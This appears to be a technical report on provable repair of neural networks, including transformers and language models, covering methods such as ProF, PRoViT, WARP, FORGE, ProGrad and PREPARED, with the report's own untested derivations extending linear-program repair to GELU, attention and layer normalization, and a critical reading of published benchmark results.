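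ProF first trains the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow their interval bounds, a step that comes with no guarantee. It then freezes these layers and repairs the last linear layer by constraint solving. The simple version of this second stage uses the same two inequalities for each product as PREPARED. The full version uses linear bounds that relate the last layer's inputs to the network's inputs and together define a polytope.

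Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with the network

$$y = 1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2),$$

where $x_1$ lies between 0 and 8 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The output should have the same sign for all these inputs, but it is 0.2 at $(4, 0)$ and −0.6 at $(8, 1)$. Each hidden neuron can reach 14, so the box allows $h_1 + h_2 = 28$. The linear bounds are

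$$h_1 \le 0.7(x_1 + 6x_2) + 4.2, \qquad h_2 \le 0.7(x_1 - 6x_2) + 4.2.$$

Adding them cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le 1.4x_1 + 8.4 \le 19.6$. The true maximum is 16. Keeping the output nonnegative requires changing the two weights by a total of 0.129 with the box, 0.098 with the polytope and 0.075 with the exact set.

With unknown weights, the program has to choose how to combine the bounds at the same time as it chooses the weights. Write the polytope as $A p \le D$, where $p$ contains the network's inputs and the last layer's inputs, and let $C$ be the vector of unknown weights, with zeros for the network's inputs. If some nonnegative multipliers $\lambda$ satisfy $A^\top\lambda = C$, then

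$$C^\top p = \lambda^\top A p \le \lambda^\top D.$$

The entries of $A$ and $D$ are constants, so these conditions are jointly linear in $\lambda$ and the weights. By linear programming duality, the best multipliers give the exact maximum over the polytope, so this step does not loosen the bound further.

ProF still needs a mixed-integer program because each person's output may be either nonnegative or negative. It uses one binary variable per person in the repair set, regardless of the network's size.

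In tests on four tabular datasets, Ma and colleagues repaired the network for 100 people at a time. Repair reduced the share of them whose prediction could change with one protected attribute from an average of 9.2% to zero. Over the full datasets, which the guarantee does not cover, the rate fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average. The polytope version changed the last layer less than the box version did and kept higher accuracy.

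The guarantee requires only that the last layer is linear and that a verifier can bound everything before it. Ma and colleagues argue that ProF can therefore scale to more complex models, but they did not test it on a transformer. Like PREPARED, ProF provides no way to edit weights that feed a softmax, a normalization or a GELU.

### Extending the method to GELU

The requirements for such edits can be worked out algebraically. The derivations from here on are this report's own and have not been tested on real models.

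GELU needs very little, because it always lies between ReLU and ReLU minus 0.17. ReLU's upper constraints therefore hold for it unchanged, and a valid lower constraint is

$$\underline{y} = c\,\underline{x} - 0.17, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1.$$

This is valid even though GELU is not monotone, because the argument compares GELU with ReLU, which is monotone. With $c = 0$, the bound is −0.17, almost exactly the minimum of GELU.

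For $c = 1/2$, the shift is unnecessary. The difference

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) - \frac{z}{2} = z\left(\Phi(z) - \tfrac12\right)$$

is never negative, because both factors always have the same sign. So $\underline{y} = \underline{x}/2$ is a valid lower bound for GELU over any range that starts at $\underline{x}$. In the worked example with two ReLU neurons, choosing $c = 1/2$ makes the same linear program valid for a network with GELU in place of ReLU. The best slope depends on the neuron, since $\underline{x}/2$ is a poor bound when $\underline{x}$ is far below zero. The shifted lines of Kern and colleagues are similar but need to be sound only over a known range, while here the line has to hold for every input.

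These constraints could make the first feed-forward matrix editable if the later layers also have relaxations. In a GPT-2 model whose normalizations divide by constants, such as Heimersheim's, only linear operations follow the GELU in the last block. A linear program could then repair that block's first feed-forward matrix over a region of inputs, with everything before the matrix frozen.

The linear program would be large. In BERT-base, this matrix has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so the program would need about 9.4 million inequalities for each token in each region. The looseness of the interval bounds would also add up over the 3,072 neurons.

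### Extending the method to attention

Whether the products of attention weights and values fit into a linear program depends on which of the two the repair can change. Suppose it edits only the value matrix $W_V$ and everything before it is frozen. A verifier can then supply a constant range for each attention weight, say from $l_j$ to $u_j$. The value $v_j$ has an unknown upper limit $\overline{v}_j$. Attention weights are never negative, so a number $t_j$ is a valid upper bound on $p_jv_j$ if

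$$t_j \ge l_j\overline{v}_j, \qquad t_j \ge u_j\overline{v}_j.$$

These are the same inequalities as for a single weight and input, with the roles exchanged. The duality argument in ProF would also let the program use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies transformers with fixed weights, likewise encodes this fact as a linear constraint.

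If the attention weights are unknown as well, $u_j\overline{v}_j$ is a product of two unknowns. This happens when a repair edits the value matrix together with the query or key matrix. It also happens when a repair edits any earlier layer, because the tokens entering the attention layer, and therefore the queries, keys and values, then have unknown ranges. The scores, which multiply queries by keys, have the same problem. The planes verifiers use for products don't help, because their coefficients are the limits of the two factors and have to be constants.

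Editing only the query matrix avoids these products. The keys and values keep constant ranges, so linear inequalities can bound both the scores and the final products of attention weights and values. The softmax must still be bounded, and the limits on its scores are now unknown. For two tokens, each attention weight is the sigmoid of a difference between scores, so Tao and Thakur's sigmoid constraints apply. With more tokens, each weight depends on several unknown differences, and their paper includes no constraints for such a function.

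There is a crude way out that works for any edit. Each output of a head before the matrix $W_O$ is a weighted average of values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

$$\overline{y} \ge \overline{v}_j \quad \text{for every token } j.$$

These inequalities are linear and sound for any attention weights. But they do not contain the scores, so directing attention to a different token does not improve the linear program's solution. Extending the method to softmax is therefore formally possible, but it is difficult to find bounds tight enough for edits to the query and key matrices to matter.

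### Extending the method to layer normalization

Like attention, layer normalization has a bound that does not depend on the edit. Each normalized entry is limited to $\sqrt{d-1}$ in magnitude, or about 27.7 when there are $d = 768$ entries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that this limit holds however much error earlier layers have added. The bound would give the next layer constant input ranges, so that layer's weights could be editable even after an earlier edit. However, the ranges would be very wide, and no edit before the normalization could tighten them.

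A better bound needs a constant lower limit $\sigma_0$ on the standard deviation. Let $z$ be the vector after subtraction of its mean. Requiring its standard deviation to be at least $\sigma_0$ is not a convex constraint, because $z$ has to stay outside a ball. A stricter linear condition can take its place. Choose a vector $c$ of length 1, for instance one that points in the direction of $z$ before the repair. The length of $z$ is at least $c \cdot z$, so the limit holds whenever

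$$c \cdot z \ge \sigma_0\sqrt{d}$$

for every input in the region. Each normalized entry, before $\gamma$ and $\beta$, then has a valid upper bound $\overline{n}_i$ if

$$\overline{n}_i \ge \frac{\overline{z}_i}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \overline{n}_i \ge 0,$$

where $\overline{z}_i$ is the unknown upper limit of $z_i$. The lower bound is similar.

For example, let $z = (1, 0, -1)$, and suppose each entry may vary by 0.1. With $c = (1, 0, -1)/\sqrt2$, the product $c \cdot z$ is at least 1.27, so the standard deviation is at least 0.73. The resulting upper bound on the first normalized entry is about 1.50, while the true maximum is about 1.28. The bound loosens as the ranges widen, and if $c \cdot z$ can reach zero, no positive $\sigma_0$ satisfies the condition. The condition also excludes any repair that turns $z$ far from its original direction, even one that would meet the requirement.

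## Edits near the output: exact last-layer repair and first-order repair with a check

A repair needs no bounds on softmax, normalization or GELU if it covers only listed inputs and leaves the layers that contain these operations unchanged. Each input then reaches the edited layer as a constant vector, which a tool computes by running the network. Only a small network remains to repair, often with at most one activation function, and its repair problem is exactly or nearly linear.

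### Repairing the last layer of an image transformer

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) applies this idea to transformers that divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Its tool, PRoViT, freezes all the transformer blocks, so the exact linear program for the last layer still applies.

That program has an unknown for every weight and an inequality for every wrong label of every image. With 1,000 labels and vectors of 768 numbers, it has 769,000 unknowns, and Nawas and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to repair more than 700 images. PRoViT therefore edits only the weights of labels that occur in the repair set. The correct label's new score must be higher than those of the other labels in this group and higher than any score the original network gave. Labels outside the group keep their old scores, so the correct label scores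 higher than them too. For 2,000 images with 40 different labels, the smaller program has 30,760 unknowns and 80,000 inequalities, compared with almost 2 million inequalities in the full one. On 700 images, the smaller program took 261 seconds and the full one took 28,115.

The smaller program is sound but not complete. Suppose the correct label scores 1 and a wrong label in the same group scores 3. Changing the scores to 2.1 and 2 would correct the image's classification, but PRoViT excludes this repair because 2.1 does not exceed the old maximum of 3.

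One experiment used 2,000 images with four labels. The images were photographs altered by adding fog, frost, snow or extra brightness and then rotated. The table gives the drawdown and the accuracy gained on other altered photographs with the same labels, both in percentage points. In each pair, the first figure is for the linear program and the second is for fine-tuning the last layer until it classified every listed image correctly.

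| Network | Drawdown | Gain on similar images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32, a transformer | 0.01 / 0.22 | 43.8 / 53.4 |
| DeiT, a transformer | −0.01 / 0.28 | 44.8 / 54.3 |
| ResNet152, a convolutional network | 11.28 / 77.92 | 52.9 / 56.6 |
| VGG19, a convolutional network | 1.03 / 56.01 | 50.1 / 52.9 |

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits transformers better than convolutional networks, and they leave the reason to future work. The linear program caused little drawdown on VGG19, a convolutional network, which suggests that the difference is partly specific to ResNet. In a separate test on ViT-B/16, another transformer, repairing 2,000 images with 40 labels took 24 minutes and caused a drawdown of 0.12 points.

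The guarantee covers only the listed images. The 2,000 images in the table come from just 20 photographs, and the gains on other photographs were measured, not guaranteed.

### Editing one layer earlier

WARP edits the layer just before the final classifier. Hsu and colleagues argue that the final layer of a text classifier is too small to satisfy many constraints, because it has only one row of weights per label. The layer before it, in the models they use, has 768 × 768 weights. The scores are

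$$s = W_c\,\sigma(Wv + b) + b_c,$$

where $v$ is the constant vector that the frozen blocks produce, $W$ is the matrix that WARP edits, and $\sigma$ is ReLU or tanh. Let $w_y$ and $w_c$ be the rows of $W_c$ for the correct label and its strongest rival. Changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ changes the margin between them by approximately

$$(w_y - w_c)^\top J\,\Delta W\,v,$$

where $J$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of $\sigma$ at each neuron's current input. This expression is linear in $\Delta W$.

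WARP uses two lists of texts. The repair set contains texts that the network gets wrong, and the "remain set" contains texts whose labels should stay the same. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the network to find the margin $g$ and the slopes for every text.
2. Find a small weight change that brings the approximate margin to at least 1 for every repair text and at least 0.3 for every remain text.
3. Add this change to the weights.
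4. Compute the true margins of the repair texts. Stop if all of them are at least 1, and otherwise return to the first step.

The second step solves a quadratic program, which has linear constraints like a linear program but an objective that may include squares. Convex quadratic programs also take polynomial time. Writing $\beta$ for the vector of unknowns, the program is

$$\min\ \frac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \xi_i$$

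subject to

$$a_i\cdot\beta + \xi_i \ge 1 - g_i, \qquad p_j\cdot\beta \ge 0.3 - g_j, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The vectors $a_i$ and $p_j$ contain the coefficients from the approximation for repair text $i$ and remain text $j$, respectively. The numbers $\xi_i$ allow a step to miss some repair targets with a penalty, but the step must satisfy the constraints for every remain text.

WARP keeps the program small by restricting $\Delta W$ to a few leading singular vectors of $W$, the directions along which the matrix can produce its largest outputs. The default is two directions, which leaves 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns. (Hsu and colleagues give 3,072, but their own formula yields half that.) The last layer of a two-label classifier also has 1,536 weights, but only the 768 differences between its two rows affect the decision. WARP with a single direction also has 768 unknowns, and it succeeded in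 three of the four configurations that Hsu and colleagues tested. Their main comparison does not include a last-layer linear program, so it remains unclear whether moving one layer earlier was necessary.

Some networks need fine-tuning before the repair because the permitted changes barely affect their margins. WARP can fine-tune the edited layer and the classifier for up to 30 steps on eight texts, keeping the version whose margins respond most strongly to those changes. This can change 592,130 parameters, and the quadratic program then keeps the weights close to their fine-tuned values rather than their original ones.

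### The same tangent in two kinds of network

WARP uses the same tangents as PRDNN. The resulting formula is exact in PRDNN's decoupled network but only approximate in the ordinary network that WARP edits, because new weights there move each neuron to a different point on the curve.

In the earlier example of a tanh neuron that had to output at least 0.9, a single step left the ordinary neuron at 0.87. A second step, using the tangent at the new weight, raises the output to 0.897, and a third raises it to 0.89995. Repeating the step in this way is Newton's method for solving equations. Tanh lies below its tangents for positive inputs, so every step falls slightly short, and the loop needs a small tolerance or a slightly higher target to stop.

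If the required output is 1.2, which no tanh neuron can reach, the loop raises the weight to 2.0, then 5.6, then about 3,900. Only the check on the true network shows that the repair has failed.

If one of WARP's quadratic programs has no solution, a repair may still exist, because the constraints are approximate and cover only a few directions. In PRDNN, an unsolvable program means that no repair of the chosen layer exists.

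For ReLU, the tangent is exact until a neuron switches on or off. One of the two models that Hsu and colleagues repaired has ReLU after the edited layer. APRNN's constraints, which prevent switching, could therefore give an exact linear program for that layer. The largest test by Hsu and colleagues, with 908 texts and 768 neurons, would need about 700,000 of these constraints.

### What WARP achieved

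Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on BERT, which applies tanh after the edited layer, and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that applies ReLU there. The tasks were classifying movie reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and predicting whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

The repair texts came from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered to mislead language models. SST-2 had 108 repair texts for DistilBERT and 105 for BERT, and RTE had 47 and 50. The remain set had 800 texts for SST-2 and 200 for RTE. Separate general sets of 2,000 and 500 texts measured side effects, and another 1,207 and 222 altered texts tested whether the repair carried over to new attacks.

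The baselines were full fine-tuning, which changes every layer, and LoRA, which uses gradient descent to train a small correction to the same layer that WARP edits. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on the repair set, the general set and the new attacks, in that order.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 5.6 / 98.2 / 22.3 | 75.9 / 97.5 / 56.7 | 100 / 93.6 / 50.2 | 100 / 91.4 / 69.0 |
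| BERT, SST-2 | 1.0 / 98.5 / 23.2 | 91.9 / 98.0 / 60.0 | 100 / 93.8 / 56.7 | 100 / 92.7 / 64.7 |
| DistilBERT, RTE | 0.0 / 99.2 / 37.4 | 62.7 / 97.0 / 32.3 | 100 / 80.8 / 36.3 | 100 / 83.8 / 44.1 |
| BERT, RTE | 10.0 / 99.0 / 39.3 | 45.5 / 99.0 / 40.6 | 100 / 87.4 / 40.1 | 100 / 86.2 / 47.9 |

WARP corrected every repair text, kept every label in the remain set, and had the highest accuracy on new attacks. It needed four to six rounds, which took 9 to 77 seconds. Both baselines used a single learning rate, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

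The repair lowered accuracy on the general set from 98.2% to 91.4% for DistilBERT on SST-2. LoRA reduced accuracy much less but left many repair texts misclassified. The general set contains only texts that the network classified correctly after WARP's preparation, so the repair can only lower accuracy on them. These figures don't include any benefit to other ordinary texts.

Users can trade accuracy on the general set for accuracy on new attacks, or the reverse, by changing the number of repair or remain texts. With ten repair texts instead of 108, DistilBERT scored 97.9% on the general set but only 33.2% on new attacks. With 2,400 remain texts instead of 800, it scored 95.8% on the general set and 64.3% on new attacks.

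### Did the repair correct the errors or reverse the labels?

The gains on new attacks may come merely from the network reversing its decisions. Both tasks have only two labels and the repair set contains only errors, so a network that reversed every decision would correct every repair text.

Without a remain set, WARP reverses nearly every predicted label on SST-2. DistilBERT's accuracy on the general set fell from 100% after preparation to 0.8% after repair. Its accuracy on new attacks rose from 20.9% to 79.5%, close to the 79.1% that reversing every label would give. The same happened with BERT.

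The remain set prevents a complete reversal, but for SST-2 both the remain set and the general set contain Yelp reviews, not movie reviews. A repaired network could do well on all the reported measures by reversing its labels on text that resembles movie reviews and keeping them on Yelp reviews. The published results do not include accuracy on unaltered movie reviews, which would show whether this happened.

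On RTE, the remain texts come from the task's own training data, which makes such a shortcut harder. The gains are smaller, and WARP's accuracy on new RTE attacks (44.1% and 47.9%) is below the 50% that random guessing between two labels would average.

### What the check guarantees

WARP's main theorem states that, if the loop stops before its limit of 300 rounds, every repair text has a margin of at least 1. This follows directly from the stopping test in the fourth step. None of the paper's three theorems shows that the loop will stop. For BERT on RTE, the quadratic program had no solution when WARP could use only one direction, and the network from that run scored 1.2% on the general set. A user should discard any run that does not pass the test.

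The test does not depend on how the weights were found. After full fine-tuning, the network also classified every repair text correctly in all four configurations, so running it on those texts gives the same guarantee about their labels. Nawas and colleagues accept this reasoning and count fine-tuning as a form of provable repair if it continues until the network classifies every listed image correctly. WARP differs from fine-tuning in how it searches for weights and in its explicit margin targets.

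The quadratic program constrains only the approximate margins of the remain set, and the stopping test does not check the true ones. On SST-2, 798 of the 800 true margins reached the target of 0.3 for DistilBERT, and 786 did for BERT. The others were slightly lower, but all the labels were correct. On RTE, every margin reached the target. Adding the remain texts to the stopping test would check their true margins too, with almost no extra computation.

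Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can make a proof about a network's formula wrong about the network as it runs. A final check on the actual network includes the rounding errors for each listed text if it uses the same software and hardware as the deployed network.

### The certified radius

WARP also gives each repaired text a certified radius. It uses the matrix norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. ReLU and tanh never have a slope above 1, so Hsu and colleagues set

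$$L = \|W\|\,\|W_c\|, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\text{margin}}{2L}.$$

The label cannot change if $v$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The difference between two scores can change up to $\sqrt2\,L$ times as fast as $v$, not $L$ times, but the radius is still valid because the formula divides by $2L$, which is larger. The formula uses only the final weights, so it also applies to a fine-tuned network.

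The radius applies to the vector entering the edited layer, not to the text. Replacing one word changes this vector through all the frozen transformer blocks, and WARP does not bound the size of that change. A guarantee about changes in wording would need a verifier such as DeepT to show that the vector stays within the radius.

On SST-2, the median certified radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues measured the distance from each new attack's vector to the nearest repaired one. For DistilBERT, only 5 of 1,207 attacks lay within 20 times the certified radius, and the median distance was about 37 times the radius, so the certificates covered almost none of the attacks in the test.

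To see how conservative the radius is, Hsu and colleagues moved each vector by 1,000 random amounts at increasing distances and recorded the distance at which the label first changed. The median was 25 times the radius for DistilBERT on both tasks, while for BERT it was 250 times on RTE and 400 times on SST-2. They conclude that the true robustness substantially exceeds the guarantee.

But random changes are a weak test in 768 dimensions, because almost all of them point well away from the nearest decision boundary. If the margin were linear in $v$, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have only about 12% of its length along the shortest route to the boundary. The test would then find the first label change at about 8.5 times the true distance. By this rough estimate, the nearest label change could be only about three times the certified radius away for DistilBERT, but it would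 still be about 30 to 50 times the radius away for BERT.

### Returning to the last layer for text generation

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts WARP's quadratic program to language models that generate text. It edits the final matrix, usually called the language-model head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This matrix is large because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. No activation function follows the matrix, so for a fixed input vector $h$ the difference between two scores is exactly linear in the weights, and WARP's approximation is unnecessary.

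Deciding what to require is harder, because a generated text has no single correct label. FORGE uses a separate model to score the toxicity of the text after each token and finds where the score first passes a threshold. It removes nearby tokens one at a time to find the one that contributes most to the toxicity. It then tries the language model's other likely tokens at that position and sorts them by whether the text would still be toxic. The quadratic program requires the language model to score its top acceptable token above the leading toxic ones.

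This margin is guaranteed only for the preceding text that produced $h$. The model uses the edited matrix at every position, so its choice of other tokens can also change. FORGE therefore generates the whole text again and keeps an edit only if the toxicity score does not rise. An edit that passes this check can still leave the text unacceptable.

Many smaller language models use one matrix both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Editing the shared matrix would also change $h$ and make the problem nonlinear again, so the head needs its own copy before the edit.

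### Constraining gradients instead of outputs

Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, present ProGrad, a method for repairing a network so that the gradient of its output with respect to its input satisfies given linear inequalities at each listed input $x$. These inequalities can express, for example, a physical law or a limit on how sharply a controller may react.

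In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input is a product of the weight matrices, leaving out the inactive neurons. ProGrad edits one of these matrices and, like APRNN, adds constraints that keep the chosen neurons active or inactive, so the gradient is linear in the unknowns. For example, if $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$ with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the neuron is active at $x = 1$ and the slope is $2w = 2$. To limit the slope to 1, the linear program has the constraints $2w \le 1$ and $w + b > 0$. Lowering $w$ to 0.5 satisfies both.

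Earlier layers may have any differentiable architecture as long as they stay frozen. In their tests on language models, Tao and Thakur edited only the language-model head. If $h(x)$ is the vector entering the head and $w_t$ is the row of weights for token $t$, the gradient of that token's score is

$$\nabla_x\,(w_t\cdot h(x)) = J_h(x)^\top w_t,$$

where $J_h(x)$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the input. Attention, normalization and gated units affect only $J_h(x)$. At a listed input it is a matrix of constants, which standard software can compute. The gradient is therefore exactly linear in $w_t$, but the method offers no way to repair the attention or normalization layers themselves.

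The tests used integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a score. It moves in a straight line from a neutral input $x_0$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient of the score $s$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x_0)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla s\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

ProGrad replaces the integral with a weighted sum of gradients at 25 points. Each gradient is linear in $w_t$, so the sum is too.

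Tao and Thakur repaired Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on SST-2 sentences that these models misclassified but larger models from the same families classified correctly. They rescaled the token contributions in each sentence to run from 0 to 1, then required the small model's contributions to be within 0.05 of the large model's for 100 sentences, or within 0.1 for 200. Rescaling involves a division, but the condition becomes linear if the program fixes which tokens have the lowest and highest contributions.

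Before the repair, between 25% and 38% of the contributions were within the limits, and afterwards all of them were. Llama's accuracy on other SST-2 sentences stayed within one point of its original 60.6%, and Qwen's rose from 85.9% to about 88%. The repairs took between 9 and 32 minutes. Two common fine-tuning methods met at most 67% of the constraints, and in seven of eight cases they reduced accuracy to about 50%. Tao and Thakur selected the fine-tuning settings that met the most constraints, so fine-tuning with other settings may give higher accuracy.

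The guarantee covers only the 25-point sums for the listed sentences, calculated in a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, and not the exact integral or any other sentence. The constraints on the language models did not require the correct label, so a model could match the larger model's contributions and still give the wrong answer.

The edit changes only how the head turns the last vector into scores. It leaves every vector before the head unchanged, so the two models can have matching contributions and still process a sentence differently. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could misuse ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations.

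## How conservative the guaranteed repairs are

Loose bounds can make a repair method change a network that already meets the requirement. Take the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + d,$$

with $d = 0$, so that the output is 0 for every input. Suppose the output must be at most 0.1 for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the repair may change only the bias $d$. No change is necessary. But interval bounds treat the two neurons separately. The first can be as high as 1 and the second as low as 0, so the bounds allow an output of 1. To bring $1 + d$ down to 0.1, the linear program lowers $d$ by 0.9. The network then outputs −0.9 for every input, including inputs that the requirement never mentioned.

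### Three costs of loose bounds

The needless change of −0.9 shows that loose bounds can make an edit larger than necessary. Two small variations on the example show the other ways they can harm a repair.

Suppose the output must also be at least −0.1. The lower bound on the output is $-1 + d$, so $d$ must be at least 0.9, but the earlier condition requires it to be at most −0.9. The linear program has no solution, so the method finds no repair, even though the original network meets both conditions.

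A user could instead ask for a guarantee over a smaller interval. If $x$ ranges only from 0 to $r$, the bounds on the output are $-r + d$ and $r + d$. For $r = 0.1$, these bounds satisfy both conditions without any edit, but the guarantee covers only a tenth of the original interval.

Users can often raise a repair method's success rate by accepting smaller regions or more damage to the network elsewhere, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the method's bounds are tight. Judging PREPARED requires knowing its success rate, how much accuracy the network loses and how large the regions it covers are.

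### The baselines with a verifier in the loop

Tao and Thakur found no efficient earlier method that solved the same problem, so they built their own baselines, which they call provable fine-tuning. Each one combines an existing editing method with a verifier:

1. The editing method updates the weights.
2. A search looks for an input in the region that violates the requirement. If it finds one, the loop returns to the first step.
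3. If the search finds nothing, the verifier tries to prove the requirement. The loop ends if it succeeds and continues otherwise.

Tao and Thakur used four editing methods: DL2, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss; SABR and STAPS, two forms of certified training, which trains against a verifier's bounds; and APRNN. To protect accuracy, they edited only the last few layers in most cases and penalised changes to the parameters and to the outputs at sampled points.

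A baseline of this kind can fail even after it has corrected the network, because the verifier may be unable to prove that the repair is correct. PREPARED avoids this because any solution to its linear program also proves that the repair is correct.

### Competition benchmarks

The widest test used 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. Tao and Thakur left out the two that need the sigmoid function and one for which the bound computation ran out of memory. In 423 cases, a network violated a single property. PREPARED repaired all 423, taking at most 45 seconds each. With a limit of ten minutes, the loop with DL2 repaired 185 and the loop with APRNN repaired 117.

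A crude repair is nearly always available for a single property, so this result does not show that PREPARED's bounds are tight. If the last layer is linear, the program can set all its weights to zero and its bias to any permitted output. The output then equals the bias for every input, and the interval bounds are exact however loose the earlier ranges were. Tao and Thakur limited each parameter change to 10, which could rule this out in some networks. The program minimises the change, so it will usually find a less drastic repair, but confirming this would require measuring accuracy, and the benchmarks do not include the data needed to do that.

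A constant network cannot satisfy properties that require different outputs, so repairing a network for all its properties at once is a harder test. PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, compared with 45 for DL2 and 48 for APRNN. Three of PREPARED's four failures were on one benchmark, where both baselines also failed every time.

### Image classifiers

The image experiments do measure accuracy. Tao and Thakur tested repair on two convolutional networks, one for CIFAR10 with 17.2 million parameters and one for TinyImageNet with 51.9 million, using 50 foggy images that each network misclassified. The repaired network had to correctly label every image whose pixel values differ from those of one of these foggy images by at most $\varepsilon$, which was 0.5/255 for CIFAR10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

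In the table, the first figure in each pair is for CIFAR10 and the second is for TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the label is correct within the same $\varepsilon$. The foggy variants column shows the number of correct labels on 200 versions of the repaired images with other amounts of fog.

| Method | Certified, of 50 | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Foggy variants, of 200 | Seconds |
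|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 / 0 | 79.24 / 28.85 | 75.77 / 20.46 | – | – |
| PREPARED | 50 / 50 | 75.25 / 28.16 | 71.45 / 16.80 | 189 / 149 | 88 / 663 |
| DL2 loop | 50 / 47 | 73.59 / 22.83 | 70.42 / 15.06 | 197 / 190 | 4,780 / 14,400 |
| SABR loop | 50 / 50 | 57.10 / 20.24 | 52.72 / 13.38 | 200 / 192 | 38 / 230 |
| STAPS loop | 50 / 50 | 57.38 / 20.84 | 54.26 / 13.14 | 197 / 191 | 15 / 112 |
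| APRNN | 5 / 12 | 78.96 / 28.75 | 75.14 / 18.61 | 113 / 115 | 20 / 417 |

PREPARED kept more accuracy than any other method that met the whole requirement, but it still lost 4.0 points on CIFAR10 and 0.7 on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy fell further, by 4.3 and 3.7 points. CIFAR10 has 10,000 test images, so a repair that added certificates for 50 foggy images left about 430 fewer test images with a certificate. A user who cares about robustness in general could end up worse off.

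These boxes have far too many vertices for APRNN, Tao and colleagues' tool, to handle. It presumably repaired only the images, which would explain why so few of the surrounding boxes passed the verifier. APRNN's accuracy on CIFAR10 was 3.7 points higher than PREPARED's, which is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by extending the guarantee from the images to the boxes.

On CIFAR10, that extension covers very little. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and $\varepsilon$ was half the gap between neighboring values, so the box around an image contains no other image that such a file can store. The guarantee matters only for values between whole numbers, which can arise when software resizes or otherwise processes an image. On TinyImageNet, every pixel value could move by a full step, to the next whole number, so each box contains a vast number of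 other storable images, although a person could not tell them from the original.

The extra change had some benefit, since PREPARED's networks classified more of the foggy variants correctly than APRNN's did (189 compared with 113 on CIFAR10).

In another experiment, which covered a much larger region, Tao and Thakur trained a small ReLU network to model a flow in the Earth's mantle, then edited it to conserve mass for every input in the convex hull of the training data. The edit raised the relative error from 0.26% to 0.50%. APRNN, which repaired only the training points, also ended at 0.50%, so extending the guarantee to the whole hull added no visible error. Looseness evidently depends on the network and the requirement as well as on the size of the region.

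### The BERT experiment

Tao and Thakur repaired only one transformer with PREPARED, a 12-layer BERT classifier for SST sentences that Bonaert and colleagues had used to test DeepT. The repaired classifier had to give the correct label for every change of at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry of the sentence's embedding, the vectors that represent its tokens. The two tests used $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0005$.

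Tao and Thakur included only the sentences that DeepT could handle, 66 at the smaller radius and 26 at the larger. SABR and STAPS do not support BERT.

| Method | Certified, of 66 | Accuracy | Seconds | Certified, of 26 | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 60 | 84.07% | – | 24 or 25 | 84.07% | – |
| PREPARED | 66 | 83.52% | 981 | 26 | 82.42% | 326 |
| DL2 loop | 52 | 82.97% | 12,108 | 23 | 79.67% | 5,610 |
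| APRNN | 61 | 83.47% | 6 | 23 | 81.32% | 5 |

For the larger radius, the paper's text gives 24 sentences certified before the repair and its table gives 25.

PREPARED was the only method to certify every sentence, and it reduced accuracy by 0.55 points at the smaller radius and 1.65 at the larger. But most of the sentences already had a certificate before the repair, which added six certificates at the smaller radius and one or two at the larger. Some of those sentences may have needed no repair, because DeepT is incomplete and can fail to certify a sentence that is robust. Tao and Thakur do not say how many of the uncertified sentences the network had misclassified.

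The 60 sentences with certificates may also have forced changes to the weights. PREPARED discards the links between DeepT's ranges, so its linear program can fail to confirm a sentence that DeepT certifies. PREPARED then has to edit the weights until its own, looser bounds are satisfied, as in the example with two identical neurons.

DL2 reduced the number of certified sentences from 60 to 52. The network did not necessarily become less robust, since the training may only have loosened DeepT's bounds. DL2 uses only whether DeepT's proof succeeded, whereas PREPARED builds DeepT's ranges into its linear program. The comparison does show that correcting the violations a search can find is not enough to produce a network that DeepT can certify.

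### How many sentences the figures represent

The accuracy losses may amount to only a few sentences. Six of the table's seven different accuracy figures match a whole number of sentences out of 182 to two decimal places. For instance, 153 out of 182 is 84.07% and 152 out of 182 is 83.52%. APRNN's 83.47% is the exception, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

If the test set had 182 sentences, PREPARED's repairs reduced the number classified correctly by one at the smaller radius and by three at the larger. Tao and Thakur say they measured accuracy on the full test set, which has 1,821 sentences according to Shi and colleagues. The reductions would then be about 10 and 30 sentences. In either case, the 0.05-point gap between PREPARED and APRNN at the smaller radius is too small to rank them.

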